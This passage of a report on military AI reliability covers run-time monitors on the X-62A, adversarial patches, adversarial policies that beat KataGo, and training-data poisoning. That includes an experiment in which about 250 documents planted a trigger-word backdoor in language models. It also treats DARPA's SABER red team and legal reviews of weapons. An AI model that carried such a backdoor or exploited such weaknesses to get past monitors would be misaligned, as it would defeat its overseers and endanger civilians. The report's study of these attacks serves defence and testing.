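In September 2024 the team tried this on a modified F-16 over five flights, while a pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The aircraft passed all 14 tests, which included a floor at 5,700 metres and a ceiling at 6,900 metres. But it exceeded the g-force limit by fractions of a g, because it responded to commands with a slight delay. Such an overshoot is impossible in the equations behind the guarantee, which also treat the aircraft as a single point and leave out the wind. The excess was harmless in this test, but it shows why a limit proven on a model should be stricter than the limit the real aircraft must stay within.

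The safeguard in these flights supervised a human, so the flights are only indirect evidence about learned controllers. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a related safeguard to a network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation that required avoiding another aircraft.

### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The modified F-16 in those tests, the X-62A, has also flown under the control of neural networks. DARPA and the Air Force's test pilot school flew it 21 times between December 2022 and September 2023, DefenseScoop (2024) reports. In an official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) describes mock dogfights in which the X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within about 600 metres of each other. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off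 but never had to during the dogfights.

The 21 flights are evidence that a learned controller can fly a fast jet near another aircraft, but they are weaker evidence of how often it would fail. Even if every flight had gone without an intervention, which Kohler doesn't claim, the method behind the rule of three could not rule out a failure rate of 13 per cent per flight. The team also made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during the testing, so the flights did not all test the same system.

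Besides the pilots, the aircraft has a system of "safety trips", dating from the 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits, and the AI had control only in tightly constrained conditions, according to The Air Current. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the trips allowed the team to update a network and fly it again within hours. This may be the greatest benefit of run-time assurance for weapons developers, because it lets them collect flight data fairly safely on a network that nobody trusts yet.

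The same approach works without a pilot on board. Thomas (2024) describes tests of learned controllers on a drone that had several layers of protection. The drone's own software clipped commands that were too large and disabled the controller if the drone broke a speed or height limit. The controller could also disable itself, and a remote pilot could switch it off at any time. Switching it off remotely needs a radio link, which an attack drone may have lost.

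The X-62A flights left out much of what makes combat unpredictable. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, as of May 2025, the aircraft did not find opponents with real sensors and did not face jamming or uncooperative adversaries. Lockheed Martin has since reported flights in which the AI responded to data from a real airborne sensor. The Aviationist (2026) describes tests of software for evading missiles, again with pilots on board who can disengage it.

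### Storing the right answers in advance

For a few tasks, engineers know the right output for every input on a grid, so they can correct a network's mistakes on that grid before it flies. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for two simplified collision-avoidance systems related to ACAS Xu, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They trained small networks to reproduce the tables of correct advice, ran them on every entry, and stored the right answer in a "safety net" wherever a network was wrong. In flight, the software checks the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

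| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored corrections (approximate) | 7,500 | 814,000 |
| Memory for networks and corrections | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point, however poor the network is; a worse network just needs more stored corrections. This is a stronger result than a test score, and Christensen and colleagues argue that it would meet several of the European aviation regulator's requirements for machine learning.

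The guarantee holds only at the grid points. The turning system uses 41 values for each angle, an average of 9 degrees apart, and the software rounds a real encounter to the nearest grid point. An earlier safety net by other researchers covered whole regions between the grid points, but for a narrower range of situations. Advice that agrees with the table also repeats any errors in it.

The method saves less memory than Christensen and colleagues' comparison suggests. They compare their results with the 4 GiB that a table for the full-scale system would need, but their simplified tables are much smaller. Storing the best advice at each grid point in one byte would take only about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents, which is less than the safety nets take. They estimate that more compact storage could shrink the larger safety net to about 20 MiB. The method may save memory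 in a full-scale system, but they have not yet built one.

A target recogniser cannot have a safety net of this kind, because no one has a table of the correct label for every possible image. Engineers could store corrections for the images the recogniser mislabelled in tests, but a drone would almost never see exactly the same image again.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers who cannot list the images on which a recogniser fails can still try to detect images unlike those in its training data. A detector gives each image a familiarity score, and a drone could switch to its fallback when the score is below a threshold. The simplest detector uses the recogniser's own confidence as the score. This can fail badly because a recogniser can be confident and wrong, as it was when it labelled the shipping container "truck". Other detectors measure how much the network's internal activity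 differs from its usual activity for each label.

Every detector rejects some familiar images and accepts some unfamiliar ones, and moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Liang, Li and Srikant (2018), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, measured both errors for a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. They set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95 per cent of familiar images. With the network's plain confidence as the score, it also accepted 34.7 per cent of images from a different collection. Their method, which rescales the network's scores and slightly alters each image before scoring it, reduced this to 4.3 per cent.

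Even the better result would cause trouble on a drone. A camera that takes 30 frames a second would set off about 90 false alarms a minute at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. If one frame in 100 is really unfamiliar, only about 16 per cent of alarms are justified:

(0.01 × 0.957) / (0.01 × 0.957 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16

The drone could wait for several alarms in a row before responding, but successive frames look alike, so a detector that is wrong about one is likely to be wrong about the next. Frequent false alarms also tempt people to weaken a safeguard. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's engineers had delayed emergency braking for this reason.

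The error rates would probably be higher in war. Photographs from a different collection are fairly easy to tell apart from the training images, but a civilian lorry with an unusual load may look much like the military trucks a recogniser was trained on. Unfamiliarity is also an unreliable sign of error. A recogniser can correctly identify a truck in strange light, and it can mistake a bus for a troop carrier in an image that looks ordinary, an error that no familiarity threshold would catch.

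### Limits that a monitor cannot check

A monitor can enforce a minimum height, a boundary, a time limit or a list of buildings that a weapon must not strike. In each case it compares a measured number with a stored one. These limits can prevent serious harm. With an accurate map, a height monitor might have kept the Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia clear of the apartment building it hit. But an attack drone has to hit its target, so its designers must switch off collision avoidance for the final approach, when it is closest to people.

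The limit "attack only lawful targets" differs from limits that instruments can measure. Whether a person or vehicle is a lawful target can depend on what they are doing, for example whether a soldier is surrendering. The monitor would need its own recogniser to determine this from the same images the network uses. If engineers had a recogniser simple and reliable enough to trust with this, they could use it to select the targets. If the second recogniser is another neural network, both may be wrong at the same time, as a camera recogniser and a radar recogniser can be.

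Run-time assurance also needs a safe fallback. For a drone searching for trucks, holding fire is usually safe, since the result is a missed target and perhaps a lost drone. For a ship that may be under missile attack, neither firing nor holding fire is safe. In 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark, whose crew did not fire back, and 37 sailors died. A year later the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Humans made both decisions, but the same two errors are possible when a monitor cannot reliably identify an approaching object.

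Designers of missile defence systems can sometimes avoid the problem by using a simpler rule. An object that flies towards a warship a few metres above the sea at 300 metres per second is almost certainly a missile, and a radar can measure its height, speed and direction directly. A monitor could therefore allow the network to fire only at objects that meet these conditions. Nobody has a comparable rule for telling a military truck from a civilian one in a city street.

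## How an opponent can exploit unpredictable behaviour

Without such a rule, a drone that hunts for trucks depends on its network, and an opponent can look for conditions in which that network fails. Suppose it fails in one of every million test conditions. The chance that 10,000 random tests all miss the fault is

(1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

An opponent who discovers the condition that causes the fault can create that condition on purpose, and the drone, like every other drone that runs the same network, may then fail every time. If nobody were trying to cause the fault, missing it would matter little, because 10,000 attacks would also have a 99 per cent chance of avoiding it.

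Random tests estimate an average failure rate,

Σ f(x) · fail(x)

where f(x) is how often condition x occurs, and fail(x) is 1 if the weapon fails in that condition and 0 if it doesn't. An opponent chooses x, so the figure that matters is the largest value of fail(x) among the conditions the opponent can create. For the one-in-a-million fault, the average is 0.000001 and the worst case is 1.

An opponent with a copy of the network can also search quickly. A computer that checks 1,000 images a second can make 3 million random checks in 50 minutes, which would probably be enough to reveal such a rare fault. The drone's makers can run the same search, but they have to find every fault, because the opponent needs only one that it can recreate outdoors.

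*AI and International Security*, a UNIDIR report by Puscas, separates unintended safety failures from deliberate attacks on AI systems. The same fault can lead to both. If a recognition system misidentifies trucks on a certain kind of gravel, the first failure is an accident, but later ones may happen because the enemy has noticed and parks its trucks there.

### Why small changes can fool a network

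Let F(x) be the label that a network gives to image x, and y the correct label. An adversarial example is an altered image x′ for which

F(x) = y, F(x′) ≠ y and d(x, x′) ≤ δ

Here d measures the size of the change and δ is the largest change allowed. If d is the largest change in any pixel value, x′ is the kind of counterexample a verifier searches for when checking local robustness. For a painted vehicle, a better measure is how much of its surface is painted, because paint can change the pixels it covers a lot.

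One reason these examples exist is that a network adds up a very large number of inputs. Take a score that is a simple weighted sum, Σ wᵢxᵢ. If every input can change by at most δ, the score can change by as much as

δ · Σ |wᵢ|

A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 values. If a recogniser's score is a weighted sum of these values and each weight has a size of 0.001, an opponent can move the score by 3.6 by changing each value by one brightness level, or 1/255, in the direction that suits them. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.004, roughly a thousandth as much. A recogniser can therefore pass every test with random noise and still fail on a change that an opponent chose. A real network isn't a single sum, but networks built from max(0, Wx + b) layers behave like one for small enough changes around most images.

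A network may rely on patterns that people would not use or even notice. When someone changes such a pattern, the network's output can change even though a person still sees the same object.

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another with different weights, which researchers call transfer. The usual explanation is that networks trained on similar images learn many of the same patterns. But transfer is far from certain. In the earlier example with fuel tanks and concrete floors, a tank on grass fooled the network from run B but not the one from run A, although both were trained on the same photographs.

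### Altering how an object looks

DARPA's *SABER*, which describes a research programme on attacks against military AI, dates the first demonstrations to 2014 and says they required control of the network's input. An enemy seldom has that control over a drone's camera image. The enemy can change the scene, for instance with a printed pattern called a patch, but light, distance and viewing angle affect how the change appears in the image. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) reported one of the first real-world demonstrations against software that detects cars in aerial images.

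These physical conditions usually weaken an attack, according to *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026). *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 30 types of patch in different light and at different angles and distances. It measured average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. The score rose from 60 to 85 per cent as the distance increased to 9 metres, and brighter light also made the attacks less effective. The weaker effect at longer distances should reassure a drone's owner, but a test over 9 metres is weak evidence about a drone hundreds of metres away.

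Tests on digital images are also a poor guide to which attack will work best outdoors. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), a pattern around the vehicle was the strongest attack on digital images, but a pattern on the vehicle generally worked better in real scenes. This may be because small placement errors and changes of viewpoint alter how a pattern beside the vehicle lines up with it.

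*ARMOR* (2026) found a printed patch nearly as effective as the digital version. The researchers then tried it on palm-sized model cars that moved fast enough to blur. An undefended detector's confidence was 0.11, and a detector with ordinary extra training reached 0.23. A third detector, trained to rely on features of the vehicle itself, reached 0.59. The test shows that blur alone does not always defeat a patch, though model cars are very different from trucks on a battlefield.

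An attack's success can depend more on the software around a network than on the network itself. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial traffic-sign systems. Some worked every time against certain functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research on academic models suggested. A likely reason is that many commercial systems store the locations where they have detected signs.

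Memory makes it harder to hide an object and can make it easier to fake one. Suppose an attack hides a sign in 90 per cent of camera frames, and a single sighting is enough for the system to remember it. If the frames were independent, the chance of hiding the sign through 20 frames would be

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

If frames were independent, an attack that creates a false sign in only 10 per cent of them would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 frames. Successive frames look alike, so the real chance would be lower. If a weapon's designers require several sightings before an attack, they make false targets less dangerous but help the enemy to hide real ones.

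Defences have improved. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks* reports an average precision of 77 per cent for one detector against six digital attacks, about 14 percentage points better than with earlier defences. Against the four attacks that someone could carry out physically, average precision was 69 per cent. Some defences also have dangerous side effects. In the tests with 30 patches, a defence called PAD did well on digital images but worse than many others on real ones, because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the image. In a weapon, this could prevent the software from detecting civilians.

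### Behaving in ways the training did not include

An opponent can also evade detection by acting strangely, without changing an object's appearance. The best-known military example comes from *Four Battlegrounds*, a 2023 book by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI. It is an anecdote without published data. Engineers spent several days teaching a robot to detect people by having US Marines walk around it. Eight Marines then tried to reach the robot undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted across the ground, one dressed as a fir tree, and two hid under a cardboard box, which a human guard would probably have noticed moving.

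Much better evidence comes from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, measured in "visits" to positions before each move. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary had access to the network's output for any position but not to its weights.

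When KataGo played without search, the researchers' first adversary got it to end games too early. A simple added rule fixed this, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The researchers then trained another adversary, which led KataGo to build a large ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, and then captured the ring. This adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which it plays much better than the best humans. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits.

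The adversary is a bad Go player and loses to human amateurs. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was little use as a warning, since it typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before KataGo lost the ring of stones.

Developers then added positions from the attack to KataGo's training, which protected it from the original adversary. After more training against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One of the other two alternated nine times between training an attacker and training the defender, and the second replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer.

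| Defence | Visits per move by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions, version of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, against a different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because the programs did different amounts of search, and more search makes a program harder to beat. The adversary that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. The defences also increased the computing power needed to find new attacks, and Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against any one fixed attack took little. In the nine-round defence, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them. But a new adversary usually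 found a variation that people could easily handle and the program could not.

The Go experiments show that a system can perform extremely well on average and still have a weakness that an opponent can easily exploit. They don't show how common such weaknesses are in weapons, which opponents cannot normally practise against thousands of times. A controller trained by reinforcement learning, like the winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials, could have similar weaknesses. Testers could look for them with the method used in these studies, by training an adversary against the controller in a simulator. Tseng and colleagues suggest measuring robustness partly by how much computing power an attacker needs to succeed, which is more informative for a buyer than a claim that the controller resisted all known attacks.

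### Corrupting the training data

An opponent who can influence the training data may be able to plant a fault instead of searching for one. Researchers call the fault a backdoor if the network behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Ordinary tests can find a backdoor only if they happen to include the trigger.

ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes a joint experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Researchers added documents containing a trigger word to the training text of language models, and the models learned to produce gibberish whenever the word appeared. About 250 documents were enough, regardless of model size. The experiment covers only the models the researchers trained, and gibberish is easy to notice. Subtly bad advice from a planning assistant would be harder to catch, but the experiment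 does not show that 250 documents would be enough to cause it.

Frequently retraining drones on recent battlefield images helps an army keep up with new tactics, but it also gives the enemy some indirect influence over what the recognition network learns. The enemy decides how to paint, park and cover the vehicles in those images. If it always showed its trucks with one conspicuous marking, the network might learn to rely on that marking, which the enemy could then remove. This example is hypothetical, and varied images would reduce the risk.

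### What an attacker needs

Many experiments give the attacker advantages that an enemy may not have. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) acknowledges that researchers have mostly worked in laboratory conditions, with full control of the data and access to the network's inner workings. The Go results also show how much access matters. When Wang and colleagues tested the adversary trained on KataGo against two other strong programs without further training, it won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo.

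An attacker may not need a copy of the network once someone has described its weakness in words. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and learned its method. Without help from a computer, he then beat a KataGo program on a public server in more than 90 per cent of games. Other players have since used the same method against several other programs.

Weapons also fall into enemy hands. Ukrainian experts could read the unencrypted data on the Russian modules from Zaporizhzhia. It is unclear from the reports whether they could also extract and run the recogniser, but an army that recovers a working module can at least show it pictures and observe the response. Encryption makes this harder, and regular updates make the captured version less useful. However, an updated network may keep the old weakness, as KataGo's did, and needs testing for new weaknesses.

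Several sensors give better protection than one. To fool a camera and a thermal sensor together, an attacker needs a condition that defeats both, and there may be none that it can create. But the sensors' failures are even less likely to be independent than in ordinary use, because the attacker looks for cases where both fail. The protection also depends on how the sensors' results are combined. If a drone attacks only when both sensors recognise a military truck, the enemy has to fool both to make it attack a bus, but only one to stop it attacking a real truck. This rule is better for civilians, but it makes the drone miss more military targets.

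### Red teams for military AI

In March 2025, DARPA announced Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a programme to build a red team, which plays the enemy and tries to make its own side's systems fail. The team is meant to test AI in autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA concedes that nobody has demonstrated the theoretical attacks in operational settings, so the risks "remain largely unknown". This lack of evidence supports neither confident claims that an enemy can defeat AI weapons nor confidence that the weapons are secure.

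The plan addresses several weaknesses in earlier experiments. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will work with different levels of access, from full knowledge of a system to almost none. It will have to consider several sensors, including cameras, laser range-finders and thermal imagers, and it will test corrupted training data. DARPA also plans to vary how noticeable the attacks are and examine their effect on the person supervising the machine.

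Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An enemy can also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data and the communication links. The schedule allows four months for planning and nine for exercises with ground vehicles, followed by similar exercises with drones.

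Companies were still joining the programme in 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to lead work on physical attacks and take part in field tests. The arms maker BAE Systems has a $3.9 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*. Neither announcement contains test results. Outsiders may never see detailed results, since DARPA must approve any publication and most of the exercises will probably be secret. The programme looks for weaknesses but doesn't develop defences, so other parts of the Pentagon will have to act on its findings.

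### Decoys have always fooled people

Armies deceived each other long before neural networks existed. In 1944 the Allies used dummy landing craft and false radio traffic to mislead German commanders about where they would invade France. Deceiving one senior commander can misdirect an entire army, so human decisions can also cause large shared errors. Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that the vulnerabilities of military AI are not fundamentally different in kind from existing cyber risks, but that the consequences change as forces come to depend on it.

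A fleet of drones with identical networks differs from a group of soldiers in ways that help a deceiver. If 100 drones run the same network, a decoy that fools one of them will probably fool the others whenever they see it in similar conditions. If each of 100 soldiers independently had a 10 per cent chance of falling for a decoy, about ten would fall for it, and the chance that all of them did would be 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Real soldiers' errors are not independent, because they share training and orders, but they still look from different places, draw on different experience and can warn each other.

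A soldier who has attacked one inflatable tank looks harder at the next, but a drone's network with frozen weights repeats the same mistake until engineers update it. An opponent with a copy of the network can therefore rehearse a deception, keep it secret and save it for the day when it matters most. The drones' owner might see months of good results before then, but they would not be evidence that the fault is absent.

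Ordinary software also has hidden faults that every copy shares, like the one that affected the F-22s at the International Date Line, but engineers can correct the responsible code. When a fault is learned, they may block one version of an attack but leave the system vulnerable to close variations, as KataGo's developers did. A human supervisor can limit the damage if the deception is obvious to people, as the ring of stones was to amateur players, and if the supervisor has a working link and enough time to intervene.

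The owner may not realise that an attack has taken place. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a study for the British Foreign Office published in September 2026, used five scenarios to examine the consequences of such attacks. It found that such attacks may favour the attacker and that the victim may struggle to tell them from ordinary malfunctions. Scenarios cannot show how often this would happen. But when a lost drone leaves no records, the enemy can repeat the attack while engineers look for a broken part.

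## What commanders must foresee, and what law and policy require

An officer decides to launch a drone, even if its network then fails by accident or because an enemy deceived it. Under the law of war, the legality of that decision depends mainly on what the officer could expect at the time. An army that cannot predict how a weapon will behave therefore has a legal problem even before the weapon strikes.

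### Why the law depends on foresight

Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, refrain from attacks that would do excessive civilian harm, and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. The main written source of these duties is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It prohibits an attack that "may be expected to cause" civilian losses excessive compared with the military advantage "anticipated", so both the losses and the advantage must be forecast. The treaty also prohibits using weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the treaty requires.

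A commander's forecast can turn out wrong without making the attack unlawful. In the Galić case of 2003, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. A commander therefore needs grounds for the forecast, and for an opaque weapon those are mostly test results.

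An officer who fires a shell picks the target and must predict where the shell will land and what the blast will do. If he launches an autonomous weapon, he must also predict what it will attack. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that he may not know which target it will strike, or when and where.

Suppose a drone's recogniser labels 95 per cent of military trucks correctly and mislabels 2 per cent of civilian vehicles as military, and the drone attacks whatever it labels as military. If a share m of the vehicles it sees are military trucks and the rest are civilian, the share of its attacks aimed at civilian vehicles is

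0.02(1 − m) / [0.02(1 − m) + 0.95m]

On a supply road near the front, where nine vehicles in ten are military, 0.2 per cent of attacks would hit civilian vehicles. In a city street where one vehicle in 100 is military, 68 per cent would. The same drone with the same test score could be lawful on the road and plainly unlawful in the street. A commander who knows the traffic can foresee this, provided the error rate is still 2 per cent. If the civilian lorries on the supply road carry loads that were missing from the training images and the error rate rises to 20 per cent, then 2.3 per cent of attacks there would hit civilian vehicles, about ten times the share he expected.

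An average can also hide how bad a single attack might be. A weapon that kills one civilian in every tenth attack and a weapon that kills 100 in every thousandth both average 0.1 civilian deaths per attack. The treaty gives no formula for weighing a small chance of a very large loss. A commander who has only a test score may not know which kind of weapon he has.

The treaty requires an attacker to keep taking precautions after launch, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Nobody can recall a drone that has lost its radio link, so its commander's judgement at launch has to cover everything the drone might meet until it lands or explodes. He can reduce what he has to foresee by choosing a short flight, a small area and a road closed to civilians, but he then loses some of the advantage of a weapon that can search on its own.

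### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. The reviewers, usually military lawyers with technical advisers, assess the weapon in its expected uses and do not approve individual attacks. They can attach conditions, such as a ban on use in towns. The protocol does not prescribe a review method or require states to publish the results, and few states have publicly described a formal procedure.

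Reviewers can use a shell's range tables and fragment patterns to work out what it would do at an untested distance. They can also reason about untested cases for a loitering munition that attacks any radar with a stored signature, because they can read the rule. For a learned recogniser, they have only test scores. They can still approve the weapon only for the tested conditions, but they have to know which differences from those conditions matter. Several neural networks trained on radar images, for example, relied on the ground around a vehicle to recognise it. A weapon with such a recogniser needs a limit on terrain, but reviewers could not tell that from its test score.

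Explanation methods could be more useful to these reviewers than to anyone in combat, because reviewers may have weeks to compare heat maps and ask engineers to test their suspicions.

Updates complicate reviews further. In its 2006 guide to weapons reviews, the Red Cross says that states should also review modifications that alter a weapon's function. A new engine or warhead clearly counts. A retrained network has the same function on paper and may get the same test score, but it may behave differently in some situations, such as when tanks are parked on grass. If a weapon keeps learning in the field, the version in use is no longer the one reviewers approved. A state could approve a range of updates in advance, provided engineers request a new review if test results change.

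The Pentagon is shortening some reviews. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a memo signed on 28 September 2026 that legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a corrected version on 10 November, which may have changed these details.

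Ten days is plenty of time to review a jammer or a net. Even for an interceptor that uses a neural network, the ten days start only after the evidence arrives, so the quality of the review depends more on the earlier tests than on the time limit. The rule about material changes matters more than the limit, because someone has to decide whether retraining the network counts as a material change.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

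DARPA's explainable-AI programme, which began in 2017 and lasted about four years, paid 11 teams to build systems that explain their outputs and to test them on people. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues summarised the results in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (2021). About 12,700 people took part in the studies, roughly 10,800 of them unsupervised, for example through an online labour market.

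In studies, participants preferred systems that gave explanations, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for an explanation to be useful and the explanation did not take too much effort to read. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases, which is when a commander would most need them. However, each research team tested its own system on its own task, and few participants resembled a crew under attack.

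A randomised experiment with doctors gives less reason for optimism. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from their records and chest X-rays. Some cases came with the output of a good model, and others with the output of a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to favour pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, which for the biased models highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray.

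| Help the clinicians received | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Good model | 75.9% |
| Good model with heat map | 77.5% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heat map | 64.0% |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Heat maps recovered 2.3 of those points, a difference small enough to be due to chance, even though the maps highlighted the wrong places and the clinicians were experts. An officer looking at a heat map of a truck would have less training in reading images and much less time.

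An explanation can improve one kind of foresight and weaken another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2021). Those who could see a simple model's full formula were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake about an unusual flat, apparently because the formula took up their attention. The difference in noticing mistakes largely disappeared when the researchers pointed out the flat's odd features.

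Explanations can also persuade people to accept an AI's answer when it is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested about 1,600 people on reviews and law-school admission questions. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and participants were no more accurate overall than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

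These results depend on how much work it takes to check an answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. In hard mazes, people relied less on wrong answers if the explanation let them check the route quickly. In easy mazes, the explanation made little difference because people could check the answer without it. A targeting assistant that cites the radio intercept and photograph behind a proposed target gives an analyst much more to check than one that only shows a heat map over a truck.

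Changing the procedure may reduce over-reliance on AI more than adding explanations does. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people think first, for instance by committing to their own answer before seeing the AI's. In the study of 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance more, but participants liked them least. An army could adopt such a step for planning staff who have hours to decide, but it would hardly be practical for an air-defence crew with only seconds.

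Little of this research uses military tasks. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to over-rely on it. Those with no experience tended to distrust it, and those with the most knowledge were better calibrated. This suggests that a short introductory course could make a crew's judgement worse. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no lives at stake.

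### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A real case from the invasion of Iraq involved Patriot, an American air-defence system that detects objects with radar, classifies them and can fire missiles at them with little or no human action. It used classification rules that programmers had written and engineers could read, not deep learning.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot system near the Kuwaiti border displayed a British Tornado jet returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the Patriot crew. The system queried the aircraft electronically and received no friendly reply, perhaps because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

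The British inquiry found that the rule for recognising such missiles was much too broad, because it covered the many kinds in use around the world instead of the few that Iraq might have. The crew's training had focused on generic threats, reacting quickly and trusting the system, and much less on spotting false alarms. The inquiry also thought that Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, because the jet's path was changing. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system reported a ballistic missile.

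A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles. When friendly sorties outnumber enemy missiles by this much, even a very accurate classifier's warnings will often be false. If it mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false warnings along with the nine real ones, so almost a third of its warnings would be wrong. A crew trained in exercises where nearly all warnings are real would have no reason to expect this.

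The army psychologist John Hawley, who studied the system for decades, blamed "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". His diagnosis fits the experiments, but the crews did not act foolishly given the information they had. The battery that shot down the Tornado lacked the communications that could have given its crew a wider picture, and the crew might have died if they had ignored a real missile.

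Readable rules did not help the crew in that minute, but they later allowed investigators to identify the faulty rule and recommend a narrower one. If a neural network had made the same mistake, the crew would have been no worse informed, but the inquiry would have been much harder.

### Wood's case for familiarity over explanation

The philosopher Nathan Wood draws a similar distinction in *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024), which argues that explainability adds little in most military systems. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, and most of the others, he writes, use AI simple enough to explain without special methods. In the remaining systems, which are opaque, explanations mainly help designers and fault investigators. The soldier who deploys the weapon gains little from them and may become overconfident.

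His claim that most military AI is simple is now outdated. The Molniya drones, for example, ran vision networks on a cheap computer. Evidence from the studies and from Patriot better supports his claim about who benefits, but he leaves out the weapons reviewer, who neither designs nor deploys the system but has the time and the legal duty to ask how it works.

Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that trust does not require transparency, because people trust each other without seeing into each other's minds. He also separates trust in a system's performance from trust in its restraint. A weapon can reliably hit enemy vehicles without taking account of the civilians beside them, and another may strike less often because its designers made it hold back. Tests could establish both qualities in an opaque system without relying on explanations.

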